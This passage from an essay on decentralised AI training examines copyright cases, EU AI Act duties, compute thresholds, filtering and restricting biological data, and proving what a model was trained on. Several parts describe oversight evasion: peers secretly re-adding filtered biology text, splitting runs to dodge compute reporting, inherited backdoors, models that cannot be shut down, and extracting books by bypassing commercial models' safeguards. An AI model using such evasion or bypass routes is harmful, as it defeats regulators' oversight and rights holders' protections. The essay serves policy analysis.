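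The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B image list, for downloading one of his pictures to check that it matched its caption. Courts in Hamburg ruled for LAION in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. This suggests that people who prepare a dataset in the EU can rely on the exception, at least if they respect opt-outs. However, LAION published links instead of the pictures, while the organisers of a decentralised run give peers the text itself.

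That difference matters because Article 4 allows copying but not passing the copies on to the public. Organisers who approve 20 partners might argue that sharing shards with them is private, but that argument would be hard to make if anyone can join the run and download a shard. A peer in the EU would also be making a new copy, and would need its own lawful access. So permissionless access, which advocates present as protection against control, makes the European exception harder to use.

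### Whether the weights contain the book

People copy the book before or during training, but the finished weights may also contain it. If they do, each person who downloads the model makes another copy of the book, wherever the training took place. Two European courts, ruling one week apart in November 2025, reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used to train it.

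In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Simple prompts had led OpenAI's models to reproduce large parts of the lyrics. The Munich Regional Court held on 11 November that the lyrics were therefore present in the weights, even though the weights are only numbers that encode probabilities. It ruled that this was copying. The text-and-data-mining exception did not apply, the court held, because it allows analysis but not the storage of works in a model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in the answers, rather than the users who typed the prompts. OpenAI could appeal, so the judgment was not final.

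In the English case, Getty Images originally accused Stability AI of using millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped this claim in June 2025, during the trial, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Stability had used rented computers in the United States. Getty also dropped its claim about the images Stable Diffusion produced, since Stability had blocked the prompts in question.

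That left a claim about imports. Under British law, it can be unlawful to import an article if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, even though it had been trained abroad. On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible model could be an "article", but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store any of the photographs. The following month, she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Getty has also sued Stability in California, where American law applies to the training.

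The two judgments conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court had seen the models reproduce the lyrics, whereas Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion's weights stored its photographs. A publisher who could get Covenant-72B to reproduce long passages of a novel would therefore have a reasonable case in Germany against whoever uploaded the weights for Germans to download. If the model had learned only general patterns from the novel, a claim over the weights would probably fail in both countries, and the publisher would have to base its claim on the copies made before and during training.

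Stability did all its training outside the United Kingdom, and the training claim against it failed for lack of evidence that any took place there. But if even one peer in an open decentralised run had trained on the photographs in London, Getty could have based a claim on that peer's copy. The United Kingdom's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a peer paid in tokens would probably not qualify.

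### Training in a permissive country

Under the Berne Convention, which has more than 180 members, each member country protects foreign authors' works much as it protects its own authors' works. A novelist in Canada therefore has rights in Germany, Japan and South Korea without registering there. But those rights differ between countries, so the organisers of a training run could choose a country whose law allows training.

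Japan is usually suggested as the place to do the copying. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to copy works for "information analysis", commercial or not. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* says this reportedly extends to material from illegal sites. That is a generous reading, because the article does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The article also covers only uses that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the work itself, so it may not protect training a model to reproduce a particular author's books. In 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs warned developers against knowingly collecting data from pirate sites.

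Singapore's section 244 is also broad, and publishers cannot override it by contract. But it requires lawful access, and people who copy a work for analysis may share the copy only to check their results or do collaborative research. Organisers could argue that a training run is collaborative research. That argument would be less convincing if the peers were strangers who had joined to earn tokens.

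For a peer that downloads a shard containing part of the novel, the position is roughly as follows.

| Where the peer is | Can it copy the shard for training? |
|---|---|
| Japan | Usually, unless this unreasonably harms the owner |
| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access and limits on sharing |
| Germany | Probably, with lawful access and if the owner has not opted out |
| United Kingdom | Only for non-commercial research |
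| United States | If it is fair use, which courts have not settled |
| South Korea | Official guidance calls for permission |

A run whose peers are in all six countries is subject to the laws of all six, which gives the novelist more places to sue. To benefit from Japanese law, the organisers would have to obtain the text, host the shards and run every peer in Japan. They would need to check where applicants are and reject most of them, so the run would no longer be open to everyone. A company with a single data centre can use a permissive country's law far more easily than a decentralised network can.

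Moving copying out of a country does not necessarily prevent that country's courts from hearing a claim over it. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed an English court to hear a claim that a man living in England had infringed American copyright. A French court can also hear a claim against a French organiser over copying in another EU country. American courts generally refuse to apply American copyright law to copying done entirely abroad. But if somebody made one complete infringing copy in the United States, some courts let the copyright owner claim profits earned from it elsewhere.

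The fifth premise is therefore mostly wrong, because at least one country's law applies to each copy. The premise is correct that the outcome is often uncertain, and in some places the copying will be lawful. But people who copy lawfully have not escaped the law, and a company in the same country could copy the work lawfully too. Decentralisation does make a lawsuit more expensive, because the novelist would have to find out where each peer was, hire lawyers in several countries and perhaps win the same argument more than once.

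### Duties for models offered in the EU

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, which avoids having to locate each copy. It imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
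- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory text, says the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the model was trained. This is meant to stop providers from gaining a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, which are the duties that matter most to the novelist. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk.

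In the European Commission's template for the summary, companies list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the most heavily used 10% of website names. Small companies can list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The novelist could see from the summary that a pirate site was among the sources, but not that a particular novel was. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, which covers copyright in more detail, promise to follow robots.txt and to collect only material they can access lawfully.

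These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine providers only on 2 August 2026, although *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* gives the 2025 date for the start of enforcement as well. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 were mainly meant to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, and kept the copyright and summary duties.

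The Act does not give a size at which a model becomes general-purpose. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 use training compute as a rough test, with a mark of 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. Covenant-72B is well above it:

4.8 × 10²³ ÷ 10²³ = 4.8 times the mark

INTELLECT-1, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, is below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, since a large model that can do just one thing, such as transcribing speech, would not count. Covenant-72B answers questions on dozens of subjects, so there is little doubt that it counts.

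It is harder to say whether Teutonic-I's selected model qualifies. With 8.6 billion weights, a model reaches the mark after about 1.9 trillion training tokens:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 8.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹² tokens

Working out the total would require records from up to 191 successive winners.

### Who is the provider of Covenant-72B?

The Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a collaboration is usually the provider, though sometimes the collaboration itself may be.

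Covenant AI is the obvious candidate because its team led the run, chose the data and published the weights under a name that matches its own. The peers supplied computing power but did not offer the model to anyone, and Hugging Face hosts the model but did not develop it. Bittensor provided the network and the payments, and most of its token holders had nothing to do with the model. Covenant AI later broke with Bittensor, but that would not change its role in a model it had already published.

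Under the Commission's guidelines, offering a model for download from a public repository can count as placing it on the EU market, although Covenant AI might argue that it has not placed its model there. The Act applies only to supply in the course of a commercial activity, and Covenant AI gave the weights away. But the run paid its contributors in tokens that people trade for money, which makes it look more like a commercial activity.

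If Covenant AI is the provider, its summary of the training data would be fairly easy to write, because most of the data came from one public dataset. The copyright policy might be harder, because Covenant AI would have to show how it had respected opt-outs in text that other people had collected.

For Teutonic-I, the provider would probably be whoever published the selected model under their own name. They would have to summarise training data that the winners were never asked to record. The organisers could not use decentralisation as an excuse, because the Act has no exception for providers who chose not to find out what data was used.

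A pseudonymous group would also be a provider, though the Commission would have no one to fine. It might have more success with companies that use the model. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market can become the provider instead. That company would have to account for training it did not do, which is a good reason to choose another model.

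There is a larger gap for people who fine-tune a published model. The guidelines treat them as providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B:

threshold: 4.8 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

fine-tuning once on all of Books3: about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

Someone could therefore train Covenant-72B further on nearly 200,000 pirated books with less than a tenth of the computing that would trigger these duties. Copyright law would still apply to their copying of the books, but they would not have to publish a summary that revealed it.

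### Objections to rules that reach training abroad

Some people object that the EU is overriding other countries' choices. Japan allowed training in order to attract AI developers, but a Japanese company that follows Japanese law now has to follow European opt-outs too. Supporters reply that training in Japan remains lawful and that the EU only sets conditions for offering the result to Europeans, as it does with other products. In 2016, for example, the Court of Justice held that the EU's ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals could apply even when the tests were done abroad to meet another country's rules.

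That comparison supports the EU's power to make such a rule, but it doesn't prove that the AI Act contains one. Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not create duties. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which does not apply to copying in Japan. On this reading, a developer that did all its copying there has nothing to comply with. But Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs, which would do little if a developer could avoid them by renting servers elsewhere. Reading the article to cover copying abroad fits the Act's purpose better, but a court would be taking a large step if it based worldwide reach on a recital. Even if the Commission is right, the novelist could not use the AI Act to claim damages for copying in Japan, and could only complain and hope that the Commission acted.

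The duties may also burden small open projects more than large companies. Checking opt-outs across billions of web pages is expensive, and *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* argues that nobody can clear rights at that scale. A volunteer group might keep its model out of Europe. But small groups rarely collect their own web text. If the maintainers of a shared dataset such as DCLM removed works whose owners had opted out, every project that used it would benefit. They would have to repeat this regularly, since owners can opt out at any time.

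The Act's more serious weakness with decentralised models is enforcement. Europeans can download weights from a site or torrent anywhere in the world, and a group that sells nothing in the EU has little to lose by ignoring the Commission. Companies with European customers have more at stake and will want to know that the models they use comply. The Act can therefore make a non-compliant model hard to sell in Europe, but it can do much less to stop people from downloading it.

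## Safety rules that depend on training being visible

A regulator can enforce a duty only if it knows that someone has it. The sixth premise of the escape argument is that authorities won't notice a decentralised training run because its machines are too scattered. A copyright owner can at least examine a model after its release, but some safety rules are meant to take effect before a dangerous model exists or before anyone can download it. Whether a developer could avoid these rules by hiding a run depends on what the rules regulate.

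| Rule | What triggers it | What an authority has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on child sexual abuse images | Having or sharing the images | Who has the files |
| Proposed limits on pathogen data | Access to certain datasets | Who received the data |
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Who the provider is and how much computing it used |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Who the developer is, how much computing it used and its revenue |

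Only the EU and Californian rules require an authority to know how much training took place.

### Abuse images and models made to generate them

Knowingly possessing or sharing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in the United States and most other countries. A developer who collects them to train an image generator has committed the crime before training starts. The organisers of a decentralised run would also be sending the images to every peer that downloaded a shard containing them. That makes the crime easier to detect, since police have long traced people who share such files over peer-to-peer networks by recording their internet addresses. Honest organisers can check a dataset against lists of known images, as LAION did when it cleaned LAION-5B, though the lists miss new images.

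Some lawmakers also want to ban the models themselves. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to generate abuse images. The offence would apply however much computing the tool took and wherever its makers trained it. That suits these tools, because people typically make them by fine-tuning a published image generator, which one person can do on one computer.

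### Filtering biological-risk text out of the training data

Text about dangerous biology is harder to regulate because most of it is lawful to own and useful to scientists. A developer can still leave it out of the training data. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI companies lists data filtering as one possible safeguard.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The researchers, mainly from EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Most of the tokens came from DCLM, the dataset that Covenant-72B later used. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on filtered versions.

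The filter had up to two stages. The first searched each document for terms common in papers on risky biology and flagged any document with at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents. In the second stage, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples judged whether each flagged document was about the unwanted subject. The strictest version of the filter skipped this stage and removed every flagged document. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

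The team measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a second version, which required them to rate each answer separately. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

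More importantly, the filtering held up when the team tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training, which covered 24,453 relevant documents twice, or about 305 million tokens. A few hundred steps can generally undo the safeguards that developers usually add after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles weakened those safeguards, but it did not make the filtered models any better at the biology test.

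O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the harmless test and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering also did not stop a model from using biological information in the prompt. None of the defences withstood further training combined with such information. The models were small and the test covered only facts, so the results may not carry over to larger models or practical laboratory skills.

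Filtering training data seems to be less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at keeping knowledge out of a model. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to answer a scientific question, but not to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

### If some peers ignore the filter

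The organisers of a run like Covenant-72B could filter the dataset once, before dividing it into shards, and every peer that followed the rules would train on the filtered text. A peer could still add the removed documents back, and Gauntlet's check on assigned data would probably not detect this.

One such peer might not achieve much. In the experiment, 305 million tokens of text failed to restore the knowledge even when the model trained on nothing else. At Covenant-72B's speed, a peer would take about nine hours to process that much text, and the validator would average its updates with those of about 16 others. But a peer could continue for weeks, several could cooperate, and nobody has tested a filter in a run of this kind.

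Organisers would be more likely to discover that a model had learned forbidden biology than that it had a backdoor, because the model should do better on a biology test. They could test the shared model regularly and go back to an earlier copy if its score rose, but they would have to do so before publishing the weights.

Teutonic-I had no common dataset to filter, and later challengers could have inherited such knowledge from a winner, just as they could have inherited a backdoor. The organisers could have added a biology test to their contest, but they could not have relied on each of more than 200 winners to filter their own data.

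### Restricting access to pathogen data

Withholding data from a peer is safer than relying on a filter the peer can ignore. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a small part of biology. It cites Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model was then poor at predictions about human viruses, but it regained some of that ability when other researchers fine-tuned it on them. Leaving data out of training therefore gives limited protection if anyone can download the data and fine-tune the model on it.

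The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers almost all biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on virus variants that are more dangerous than those found in nature. Controls increase with each level. They start with managed access and records of who downloaded what, and end with a trusted research environment, where scientists submit code to run on the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. They could not take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

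An independent board would write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with one of the proposal's designers, says the rules would affect about 1% of data. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework.

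The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that restricting large amounts of biological data would be impractical and would probably hinder research. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal is much narrower, but even narrow rules could cause delay in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a scientist's blog post, considers how the levels would have worked at the start of the pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but scientists may need to share data in the days before.

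These controls do not require anyone to see a training run. An authority would watch a limited number of laboratories and databases instead. Producing such data takes equipment and expertise that most AI developers lack. A permissionless run could not lawfully use the most restricted data, because its peers would need approval and the weights could not leave the secure environment.

However, the controls would cover only new data. Existing datasets are already on too many computers to control, and one leak onto a peer-to-peer network could spread a new dataset just as widely. The proposal also requires every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules, because a file published in one country is available in the others.

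### Why some duties depend on the amount of computing

Most safety duties for general AI models depend on how much computing developers use in training rather than on the data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, supports this approach because developers need computing to train a model, can estimate the amount beforehand, and generally get a more capable model by using more. Large amounts are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The article recommends using a threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, since computing is only a rough guide to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) takes the same view.

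The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Its provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing if it has comparable capabilities.

California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, every developer above this threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

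Covenant-72B took about a two-hundredth of the computing that triggers California's duties. It is also far below the EU's threshold:

10²⁵ ÷ (4.8 × 10²³) ≈ 21 times its computing

No known decentralised run has come under either set of duties, so whether authorities can see such runs does not yet affect how the duties apply. If the compute used in decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, a run would pass the EU's threshold in about a year. At fivefold growth, it would take nearly two years.

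California's law defines a developer as a person who trained a model or "initiated the training", which fits the organisers of a decentralised run well. If the run passed the law's threshold, they would have the basic duties, but few would have the $500 million in revenue that triggers the heavier ones. Most could therefore avoid the heavier duties without hiding the run.

Authorities mostly depend on developers to report their own computing. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) attributes this to the lack of any technical way to verify a training run. A company with staff, investors and customers takes a serious risk if it lies, but an unknown group risks less, so authorities would need some other way to find its machines.

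### Splitting a run, spreading capabilities and shutting models down

Safety rules that depend on training being visible have usually relied on size, because until recently the most advanced models had to be trained at a single site (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026, *Pooling Europe's compute*), and a site that large is hard to hide. Kryś and colleagues see three ways training over slow connections could weaken this control.

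Kryś and colleagues' first concern is that a developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. They call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. Splitting does not change the developer's duties. The EU counts all the computing used to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and producing synthetic data, and California also counts later training. But a cloud company that sees only one part may have no reason to report it. They think cloud companies could detect some split runs by sharing information about customers, but found that work on such checks was progressing too slowly. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try splitting a run this way.

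Capabilities could also spread to people whom regulators do not supervise. Today decentralised training adds little to this, because companies have published stronger models than Covenant-72B that anyone can download. Decentralised training would matter more if companies stopped publishing such models. Kryś and colleagues do not assume that this spread would be harmful, and they think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime.

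Losing the ability to shut a model down is harder to remedy. The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model and can fine it for refusing, but the provider cannot retrieve copies that other people have downloaded. Kryś and colleagues point out that authorities keep some control even after a model's weights are published, because running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, usually in data centres that an authority can find. If the peers in a network ran the model together, as in Long's "No-Off Problem", authorities would lose that control too. While Covenant-72B was being trained, however, an authority could have stopped it through its organisers or validator.

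### Whether a large run could stay hidden

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing, think the worry about hidden training runs is exaggerated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Even if a frontier run were split among several data centres, each one would be too big to hide, and laying the cables to connect them would be conspicuous.

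Leading AI companies are still building very visible sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. But these companies are not the only owners to watch. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the leading developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

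Heim and Pilz also assumed that frontier models would keep needing more computing. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its Claude models that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which weakens that assumption. backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such plan would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the grounds that only monitored clusters could make full use of them. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the algorithms becomes riskier. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because it needs less communication between sites.

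A more basic obstacle to keeping a permissionless run secret is that it has to advertise. To attract the roughly 2,700 peers needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, its organisers would have to tell strangers how to join, and an official could read the same instructions. The sixth premise is therefore false for open runs. The premise is more plausible for a company or government that secretly connects its own machines, but that is distributed training under a single organisation. It also holds for someone who fine-tunes a published model on one server, but no compute threshold is designed to catch fine-tuning on that scale.

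Thresholds have weaknesses unrelated to decentralisation. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold lets more capable models fall below it, because developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing. Ball notes that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion weights matched it on some important tests.

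Such gains in efficiency left some of Anthropic's leading models below California's threshold, even though Anthropic was a well-known company with nothing to hide. SB 53 allows for such changes by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered.

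One alternative is to measure the model instead of the computing used to train it. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to set limits based partly on pre-training loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Because Covenant-72B's weights are public, a regulator could measure its loss without knowing anything about the peers that trained it. However, loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and testing published weights cannot prevent their release.

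### What it would cost to make training more visible

Robi Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026) concludes that developers could evade compute rules at extra cost. It recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and computing cluster registration.

Tracking powerful chips would mean recording who buys each one and who owns it after every resale. This would be easiest for new data-centre chips, which come from a few manufacturers. Owners of the millions of older chips already in use would have to declare them. A register of owners reveals fairly little about what they do, but a chip that reports its location or accepts a remote shutdown command reveals more and creates a target for hackers. Nvidia raised the hacking risk in August 2025, when it argued against building off switches into its products.

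Registering clusters would cover universities, film studios and weather services that have no interest in training frontier models. Officials would also need a way to tell what a registered cluster was doing. In its *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports international restrictions on AI training, describes methods meant to limit the intrusion. One method distinguishes training from other work by a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data. Another keeps hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an inspector can later check particular records without holding the data. Both would still require owners to accept permanent monitoring, and power consumption alone can reveal when a business is busy.

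Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, as banks do. Checking everyone would be expensive and would reveal the identities of many people who rent a few chips for ordinary work, so proposals usually cover only large customers. Ball objects that evaders would know to stay below any published cut-off. He also fears that heavy controls would lead developers to hide their work, leaving governments with less influence than before.

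Whistleblowing burdens lawful users the least, because nobody has to monitor their machines. MIRI considers legal protection for whistleblowers easy to introduce, since it needs no new technology, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California has already extended such protection. But SB 53 protects employees, and a peer who earned tokens in a decentralised training run would probably not count as one, even though dozens of such peers might be in a position to report something dangerous.

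## Proving what a model was trained on, and what courts can order

The seventh premise of the escape argument is that once a model is released, nobody can prove what it was trained on or undo the result. These are separate claims, because a publisher might prove that a model was trained on its novel and still be unable to recall copies of the model.

If the developers' records can't show what a model was trained on, as with Teutonic-I, a claimant has to test the finished weights. A civil court generally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, so the test doesn't have to be perfect. But the court needs to know how often the test wrongly indicates that a developer used the data.

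### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. A model usually predicts a passage slightly better if it has trained on it, so in the simplest version the tester measures the model's loss (prediction error) on the passage and answers "yes" if the loss is below a cut-off.

A model can have a low loss on a text it was never trained on, such as a fairy tale full of stock phrases. Some testers therefore compare the result with that of a second model, or look only at the words the model predicted least well. They still have to measure the false positive rate, using texts that resemble the disputed one but were definitely not in the training data. If a test wrongly flags 5% of unused books, a publisher that checks 1,000 books, none of which the developer used, will get about 50 false alarms.

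*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The models' training set, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could check the answers. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random training text as more likely to have been used than a random unused one, which guessing would achieve half the time. In most settings the methods scored below 60%. Detection is difficult because a large model is typically trained on each text only about once, among billions of others, which leaves little trace, and because many unused texts closely resemble used ones.

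Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but their test sets were flawed. One popular set used older Wikipedia articles as the training texts and articles about events in 2023 as the unused ones. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated the two groups by the dates mentioned in the texts, without using any model. At a 5% false positive rate, this method identified about 94% of the training texts, compared with about 43% for the best published method. They found similar flaws in seven other test sets.

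Membership inference is weak evidence about a single book. A publisher can get stronger evidence by pooling results from its whole catalogue, but it still needs comparable text that the developer can't have had, such as unpublished drafts by the same authors.

### Planted marker texts

A publisher can prepare a fair comparison in advance by planting a marker text, sometimes called a copyright trap or canary. Suppose it generates 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random, hides it in the online edition of a book and keeps the other 999 secret. The publisher later measures a model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never trained on the planted sentence, that sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of the few sound forms of proof, because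 the random draw determines the rate of false positives.

The model also has to memorise the marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted markers in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on those books. Existing tests could not detect markers repeated 100 times. When markers of 100 tokens were repeated 1,000 times, the tests scored 75% on the scale Duan and colleagues used. Those repetitions add up to 100,000 tokens, about three quarters of the length of an average book in Books3. Developers also routinely delete repeated passages when they clean a dataset, which would remove many of the markers.

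Markers can't help with books already circulating without them. They also don't identify who copied a book, which matters in a training run where any of several dozen peers could have added it.

### Extracting memorised text

The most persuasive evidence that a model was trained on a book is that it reproduces the text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books from Books3 they could extract from 14 models with published weights. They chose half the books at random and the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

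They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

chance of an exact continuation = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the correct first token, and so on. If every token has a probability of 90%, the result is about 0.5%. At 50% each, it is about one in a quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if this result was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters until the end of the book.

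To check for false positives, the researchers ran the same test on four books published after Meta's Llama 3.1 models were trained. In one, a novel, no passage came close to the cut-off except the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The model had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of reproducing the likeliest of the other passages. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced Bible verses and part of a Barack Obama speech that one of the books quoted, presumably because many websites quote them too. A claimant therefore has to use passages found only in its own book.

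Most models had memorised little of most books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3, but it had memorised a few books almost completely. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book made up of pieces that a model had at least a 1%, or at least a 50%, chance of reproducing.

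| Model | Harry Potter, at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on Books3, which contains both novels, so a failure to extract *Sandman Slim* is no evidence that a developer left it out. The result also depends on how much text the tester supplies. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they supplied 50 tokens, and nearly 80% when they supplied 800.

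Extraction can also go beyond short passages. Given the first few words of a Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B generated almost the entire book. The output scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Extraction shows that a model learned a text, but not whether the developer got it from a purchased copy, a pirated one or a long quotation on a fan site. That distinction was crucial in Anthropic's settlement. To prove piracy, a claimant would still need download logs, a dataset list or a witness.

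The differences between books also make it harder for authors to sue as a group. In an American class action, the members have to share the main factual questions, and Cooper and colleagues doubt that authors can meet this test if a model has memorised one book but not another. Separate lawsuits cost more, and authors are less likely to recover that cost from a decentralised group with little money to pay damages.

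### Commercial models and published weights

Companies that sell access to a model often add safeguards to stop it from reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether they work. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract books from four commercial models and counted only long passages that matched nearly word for word. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

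| Model | Share of the book extracted | Safeguards bypassed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The team used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. The figures also come from an especially well-known book. Across the 11 copyrighted books the team tried, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

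Text that a claimant can extract only by defeating a model's safeguards is less useful as evidence. It still shows that the model memorised the book, but the company can argue that ordinary users would never see the text and that whoever extracted it shares the blame.

Published weights remove most of these obstacles. The claimant can compute the probability of each token directly, without needing a company's permission or having to get past safeguards. The experiments by Cooper and colleagues took about three GPU-hours per book and model on average, so a publisher could test Covenant-72B on a rented server. The organisers can't change a copy that the publisher has already saved, and a court-appointed expert can repeat the test on the same file.

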